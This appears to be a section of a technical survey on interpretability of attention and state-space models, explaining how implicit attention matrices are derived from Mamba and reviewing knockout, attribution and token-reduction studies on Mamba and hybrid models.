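The circuits were much smaller in the sparse models. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90 percent of the original GPT-2's behaviour when it copied a sequence of letters, and 9 heads in the sparse version. Across their tasks, which included versions of the name task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

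Attribution graphs also became easier to use. On average, a link between two features in the sparse GPT-2 depended on 3.4 times fewer heads, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. When the model completed a sentence about the opposite of "large" with "small", five heads accounted for 80 percent of the influence, compared with more than forty in the original model.

Draye and colleagues described this example as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' study of opposites, but "opposite" features acted on the queries in Claude 3.5 Haiku and on the keys in the sparse GPT-2.

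A more basic problem is that the sparse model is a different model from the original. Training may have moved the computation into fewer heads instead of revealing the heads that already did it. When Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model, some of the surviving heads changed roles during retraining. A small circuit found in a sparse model therefore reliably describes that model, but it is only a hypothesis about how the original works.

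*Legible-by-Construction* also changes the model, by limiting every number in a head's value vector to between 0 and 1, so that each can indicate how strongly some property is present at a token. Training penalties encourage the numbers to be near 0 or 1 and, in some designs, to be high only in a few contexts. In models with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of these numbers became selective detectors. The models performed about as well as an ordinary model on language benchmarks, though each design was trained only once. An earlier attempt to make each head's output correspond directly to words failed because the values stopped varying with the input. The method makes it easier to name what a head carries, but it leaves the queries, keys and softmax unchanged, so it doesn't explain why the head attends where it does.

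## Recovering attention matrices from Mamba

Unlike the models in the earlier cases, Mamba, a language model architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, doesn't compute attention weights. Researchers have used algebra to derive matrices from it that resemble attention patterns, and have used these implicit attention matrices to make heatmaps and run knockout experiments. This raises the question, which doesn't arise for transformers, of whether weights that the model never computes can show where information travels.

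### A memory of fixed size

Mamba is a state-space model. It keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, called the state, and updates them at each token. A transformer's store of keys and values grows with each token, so Mamba needs much less compute to process long texts.

A Mamba layer splits its input into many channels, each with one number per position. Every channel has its own state and follows the same two equations:

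h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at position t, h_t is its state (a list of N numbers, all zero at the start) and y_t is its output. A_t multiplies each number in the old state by a factor between 0 and 1, so it controls how much the channel forgets. B_t controls how the new input enters the state, and C_t controls what the channel reads out.

Most earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every position. Mamba computes them from the current token, so it can keep some tokens in the state and let others fade. A_t and B_t both depend on a step size that the layer computes from the token. With a larger step, the channel retains less of the past and gives the new input more weight.

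Mamba has no attention map to read, because each channel carries information from earlier tokens only in its state, a set of N numbers. By the hundredth token, the state combines the contributions of all the earlier tokens, with no record of how much came from the third token or the fiftieth.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, recovered the separate contributions by substituting the first equation into itself. For the first three positions, this gives

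y_1 = C_1 B_1 x_1

y_2 = C_2 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2

y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. In general, the weight of input j in output i is

M_ij = C_i (A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1)) B_j

The product in brackets contains one decay factor for each position from j+1 to i. When i = j, there are no decay factors and the weight is C_i B_i.

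For example, suppose the state is a single number, with A_2 = 0.5, A_3 = 0.9, B = (1, 2, 1), and C = 1 at every position.

| Output position | Weight on x_1 | Weight on x_2 | Weight on x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1 |

If the inputs are 4, 1 and 2, the state is 4 after the first token, 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4 after the second, and 0.9 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 5.6 after the third. The last row of the table gives the same answer, 0.45 × 4 + 1.8 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.6, because the table represents this part of the layer exactly.

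The first two tokens contribute 1.8 each, even though the second has four times the weight. As in a transformer, the size of a contribution also depends on what the weight multiplies.

### How the table differs from an attention pattern

Mamba has no softmax, so the weights in a row need not sum to 1. The last row in the example sums to 3.25. The weights in a row can also all be close to zero, so a channel with nothing to read doesn't need an attention sink.

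Weights can be negative because B and C can have either sign. If C_3 were −1, every weight in the last row would change sign. The plots that Ali and colleagues compared with transformer attention patterns show absolute values, rescaled to a common range, so they don't show which tokens pushed the output up and which pushed it down.

The weight between two positions also depends on the tokens between them. If the second token had a decay factor of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the weight of the first token in the third output would fall from 0.45 to 0.009. In a transformer, the score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and within a layer the tokens between them affect the weight only through the softmax normalization.

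Ali and colleagues showed what this makes possible with a task in which a channel has to output the number of consecutive ones up to the current position. The channel can do this by adding each input to its state, with a decay factor of 1 when the input is 1 and 0 when the input is 0. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the state is then 1, 2, 0, 1. A single attention head without positional information can't do the task. It gives the same output at the end of 0, 1, 1 and of 1, 0, 1 because it averages the same three values, but the correct counts are 2 and 1.

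Finally, Mamba has far more tables than a transformer. A small version of Mamba for images has 384 channels per layer, while a transformer of similar size has three heads. Each channel's table is a sum of N tables, one for each number in the state. If we count those separately, Mamba has about a thousand times as many tables as the transformer. They vary less than one might expect from that count, because all the channels in a layer share the same C and differ only in their decay and step size. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats a Mamba layer as a large number of very small heads.

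There are too many tables to inspect one by one, so Ali and colleagues averaged them over channels. This has the same drawback as averaging over attention heads, and positive and negative weights can also cancel.

### Adding the convolution and the gate

The formula covers only the state-space step. A Mamba block, which replaces both the attention layer and the MLP of a transformer, does several other things:

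1. A linear map turns the residual stream vector at each position into channels.
2. A short convolution mixes each channel's value with its values at the few positions before.
3. An activation function, SiLU, multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, a value between 0 and 1.
4. The state-space step carries information along the text.
5. A gate, which the block computes from the vector at the current position, multiplies the output of each channel.
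6. Another linear map converts the result back, and the block adds it to the residual stream.

The same three researchers extended their formula to steps 2 to 5. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, wrote the whole sequence as a product of four tables:

H = G M S K

K contains the convolution weights, S contains the sigmoid values from step 3, M is the original table, and G contains the gate values. S and G are diagonal because they act on each position separately.

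The extra steps can change the ranking of tokens. If the convolution averages the current and previous positions' values, and we ignore the activation, the last row of the example changes from (0.45, 1.8, 1) to (1.125, 1.4, 0.5), so the first token now has more weight than the third. If the gate at the third position is 0.1, the row becomes (0.1125, 0.14, 0.05), and the channel contributes little at that position however the weights are distributed.

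The convolution can also do what a transformer needs a separate head for. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studies small models that learn to recall which value followed a given key. In these models, the convolution copied the values unchanged but shifted the keys by one position. The layer could then match a query with the token before each value, which is what an induction head does with the help of a previous-token head. The implicit matrices of the trained models closely matched the ideal pattern for the task, so they were easy to interpret, at least in this simple setting.

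Wolf and colleagues applied the same approach to other recurrent designs, including Griffin and RWKV. Both combine a linear recurrence with a short filter and a gate, so the same kind of product describes them. For Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, they also included a normalisation step.

### Testing the tables as explanations

Both papers tested the attention matrices on image classifiers, where each token is a small patch of the image. They compared Vision Mamba with a vision transformer of similar size, using three kinds of map: the average raw weights, attention rollout, and an attribution method that also uses gradients for the predicted class.

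The first test masked between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels, starting with those the map ranked as most relevant, and measured the average accuracy. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly. The second test masked the least relevant pixels first, and with a good map, accuracy should stay high. The third test measured the overlap between the region the map highlighted and the region people had outlined as the object, as a percentage of the total area covered by the two regions.

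| Test | Map | Mamba, first formula | Mamba, full formula | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Raw weights | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| | Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| | Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Raw weights | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| | Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
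| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Raw weights | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
| | Rollout | 51.5 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| | Attribution | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

The full formula beat the first one in every row, and this comparison is the most reliable because both columns describe the same model. Comparisons with the transformer are harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues noted that accuracy under the first formula was often lower than the transformer's in both masking tests, but this may only mean that Vision Mamba copes worse with blacked-out patches. They explicitly did not conclude that either model was easier to explain.

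The overlap test is weaker evidence than the masking tests because a map can score well by looking plausible to people, even if it does not reflect what the classifier relies on.

Wolf and colleagues also tested which parts of the formula mattered. With the attribution method, the overlap was 53.2 percent for the state-space step alone and 62.5 percent for the full formula. Leaving out only the gate gave 55.8 percent, and leaving out only the convolution gave 50.6 percent, which is worse than the state-space step alone. The activation hardly mattered. Including more of the block therefore does not always improve the formula, although the full formula was clearly the best.

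The improvement was smaller on text. On science questions, Wolf and colleagues replaced words with blanks, starting with the least relevant, and measured how much the model's outputs changed. The full formula reduced the change by 10 percent in a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 13 percent in one with 2.8 billion. When they started from blanks and restored the most relevant words first, the improvement was about 2 percent.

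### Cutting links between tokens

These tests remove parts of the input, so they don't show whether information travelled along a particular link. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for a way to repeat attention knockout on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, but found it difficult to stop one token from influencing one particular later token. The convolution mixes each token into its neighbours before the state-space step, and the activation that follows is nonlinear, so there is no simple way to remove the token afterwards. Setting an entry of M to zero doesn't solve the problem. According to the project's web page, the weights of Ali and colleagues start from the convolved token, which already contains information from neighbouring tokens.

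A blunter method is to replace a token's input to the convolution, in ten layers at a time, with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks the token's information from reaching any later position through those layers. In a test on 700 facts, blocking the words outside the subject in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50 percent. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the early layers, where the model presumably combines the tokens of the subject's name, and in layers 43 to 48 of 64.

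This resembles what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2. Activation patching on 400 facts supported the comparison, because the output of the state-space step mattered mainly at the last position in late layers, as attention output does in GPT models. However, blocking a token from all later positions also affects the positions between it and the end of the prompt, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine what information had reached the last position directly.

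In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues cut single links between tokens by setting the chosen entries of the implicit matrix to zero in nine consecutive layers. In one respect this is cleaner than knockout in a transformer, because without softmax, removing one weight leaves the others unchanged. But the intervention doesn't block the convolution, so a token can still influence its close neighbours.

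The experiment used 672 facts that every tested model completed correctly. The table shows how blocking links to the last position changed the probability of the correct answer. Falcon-Mamba is a larger model based on the original Mamba design.

| Link blocked | GPT-2 | Mamba and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | Falls in late-middle layers | Falls in late-middle layers | Falls in late-middle layers |
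| From the relation words | Falls most in very early layers | Falls in later layers, then rises sharply | Falls in later layers, then rises sharply |
| From the first token | Falls clearly | Little effect | Little effect |
| From the last position to itself | Little effect | Rises to nearly 1 in the final layers | Little effect |

The result for the subject is the strongest evidence that implicit weights can locate real information flow. The same intervention had its main effect at a similar depth in models with and without attention, and this pattern held at other model sizes. The first token's lack of effect also makes sense, since Mamba's channels don't need a sink.

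The results for relation words seem to conflict with those of Sharma and colleagues, who found an effect in early to middle layers, but the two studies blocked different things. Relation words may first pass information to nearby positions, which only the broader of the two interventions would prevent. The last position may read directly from the relation words only in later layers.

### An answer that becomes almost certain

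The strangest result is in the last row of the table. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last position from reading its own input in the final nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Further tests traced the rise to the last layer but did not explain it.

This link may normally carry information against the correct answer, or the intervention may just make the model more confident in its first choice. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the dataset contained only facts the model already got right, so its first choice was always the correct answer. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on questions the model gets wrong. If the probability of the wrong answer also rises to nearly 1, the intervention is exaggerating the model's existing preference.

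Some of GPT-2's late components lower the score of the leading answer. The last layer of Mamba may do something similar, but this is a guess. Either way, the rise is a reason to be cautious about knockout, because blocking the link made the model more confident than it normally is.

Endy and colleagues also sorted each layer's channels by how quickly their states decay. Blocking only the slowest-decaying third between the subject and the last position had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had almost no effect. The formula largely predicts this, since a weight that includes many small decay factors is already close to zero. The result still suggests that the slowest-decaying channels carry the subject's information.

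### A route or a summary

In a transformer, position 100 can read the value at position 3 directly. In Mamba, information from position 3 has to remain in a state of N numbers while the layer updates those same numbers with 97 more tokens. The weight M_100,3 condenses that process into one number. It correctly gives position 3's share of the output, but the layer has no separate connection between the two positions that it could open or close.

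This restricts the patterns Mamba can produce. If two tokens enter the state in the same direction, no later position can read one without the other. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) measures the restriction by the rank of a block of the matrix, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in it. In its example, the rank was 256 for softmax attention, at most 64 for linear attention (a simpler kind without softmax), and in between for Mamba.

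The weights also describe only one input sequence. A token affects its own input x_j and determines its decay factor, which changes the weights of all earlier tokens. In the example, replacing the second token with one that has a decay factor of 1 would double the first token's weight in the third output, from 0.45 to 0.9. So multiplying a token's weight by its input doesn't predict how the output would change if the token were different. Attention patterns have the same limitation, so attribution graphs that hold them fixed can miss how a token affects the output. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) points out that the weights' dependence on the input also violates an assumption of layer-wise relevance propagation, a standard method for distributing a model's output score among its inputs.

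The full formula also holds the sigmoid in the activation fixed. This gives the right output but can mislead about how the output responds to a change in the input. For instance, at an input of −2, SiLU multiplies the input by 0.12, so the table contains a positive factor. Yet a small increase in the input would lower SiLU's output, at a rate of about 0.09 per unit.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledged that researchers can approximate the mixing step of any network as a weighted sum. They count a layer as attention only if its weights depend on the input, which excludes most state-space models before Mamba. That is a sensible way to classify layers, but it doesn't make the weights a faithful explanation. The original matrix M is best understood as an exact account of how one step combined its inputs on one text. It doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on a particular entry, and the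 knockouts have tested that only for groups of entries across several layers.

### When the exact weight is a poor guide

Mamba-2 makes the structure of the weight easier to see. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) describes its central operation as linear attention with a decay mask. Linear attention multiplies each value v_j by the match between a query q and a key k_j, without softmax. The sum can then be regrouped:

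Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

The bracket on the right has a fixed size, and the model can update it token by token without storing the earlier keys. In Mamba-2, C_i acts as the query and B_j as the key, so the weight separates into two factors:

weight = (decay between j and i) × (C_i · B_j)

The first factor depends on how much the layer has forgotten since position j, and the second on how well the two positions match.

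In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared these factors while trying to speed up a 12-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. The model has 28 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. They ranked the video tokens by their importance to the question and kept about a quarter of them. The table shows the average score on three benchmarks for each measure they used to rank tokens in the Mamba layers. The score without reduction was 61.97.

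| Where the researchers dropped tokens | Exact weight | Match only, without decay |
|---|---|---|
| All attention layers and a few Mamba layers | 54.25 | 61.88 |
| All attention layers and more Mamba layers | 53.88 | 61.47 |
| All attention and Mamba layers | 60.59 | 61.98 |

The exact weight was the worse guide to which tokens to drop every time, by up to 7.6 points. In some layers, the decay made the weights of early video tokens almost zero, however relevant they were to the question. Those weights may have accurately measured what the layer read. But a token with almost no weight in one layer can still matter to the next, so dropping it can do damage that the weight does not measure.

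Decay can also make the maps uninformative. *Sequential Token Merging* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) found that implicit attention maps for Vision Mamba were strongest around the classification token whatever the image contained, and attributed this to the decay factors. Heatmaps of the state, which also include the inputs, followed the content of the image much better.

Jiang and colleagues found a further complication: information from a dropped token can persist in the tokens that remain. They compared the vectors of the most important tokens in a normal run with those from a run where the other tokens were absent from the start. In one setting, the angle between the two was 45 degrees in the hybrid model and 22 degrees in a transformer, so the retained tokens had evidently absorbed more from the other tokens in the hybrid. But the transformer's angle is not zero, so its tokens had absorbed some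 information too. The two models also differ in more than their architecture.

### Models with both kinds of layer

Hybrid models keep a few attention layers for looking things up and use recurrent layers that need less compute, such as Mamba, for the rest. Some early evidence suggested that the attention layers do all the retrieval, in which case an attention plot might show most of what matters. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that hybrids retrieved information almost perfectly with only 15 percent of their attention heads, but failed completely with none. It concludes that state-space layers do not contribute to retrieval. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) likewise found that steering the attention layers had the larger effect in both hybrids it tested.

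The conclusion about state-space layers doesn't follow from the ablation. If retrieval fails without attention, attention is necessary, but the state-space layers may still determine which tokens the attention layers attend to.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) tested this with two-step questions. In one story, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, and the model has to give the ball's location. They copied the residual stream vector at the last position into a run on a different story, in which Alice is in the garden. If the vector already contains the answer, the model should favour "office". If it contains only the name "Alice", the later layers should look her up in the new story and favour "garden". They also put another person at the position where the first story had mentioned Alice's location, to detect a vector that only points to a place in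 the text.

In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from NVIDIA, the vector increasingly favoured Alice's location in the new story up to the input of the last attention layer. After that layer, it favoured the answer from the original story. Attention layers accounted for 95 percent of this change, although they are only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between positions. When Kale and colleagues moved Alice to yet another place, that place ranked first among seven candidates 86 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance.

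The recurrent layers supplied the name to search for. Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a story about Bob. In all four hybrids they tested, this weakened the search for Alice and partly redirected it to Bob. Replacing the outputs of other recurrent layers also redirected part of the search to Bob, but left the search for Alice almost intact. The selected layers were therefore necessary for finding Alice, but the evidence that they carried Bob's name is less specific. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes similar roles in hybrids with linear attention, where the recurrent layers store the target of the search and build the vector from which the attention layer computes its query.

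An attention plot for Nemotron-H could therefore show the last position reading about Alice's location without showing that recurrent layers had determined whom to look for. It could also miss the model retrieving a fact from its context through the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which have no attention weights to plot. When Kale and colleagues changed a fact in the memory of these layers, the odds of the new answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in some hybrids, but three of the seven they tested showed no such effect.
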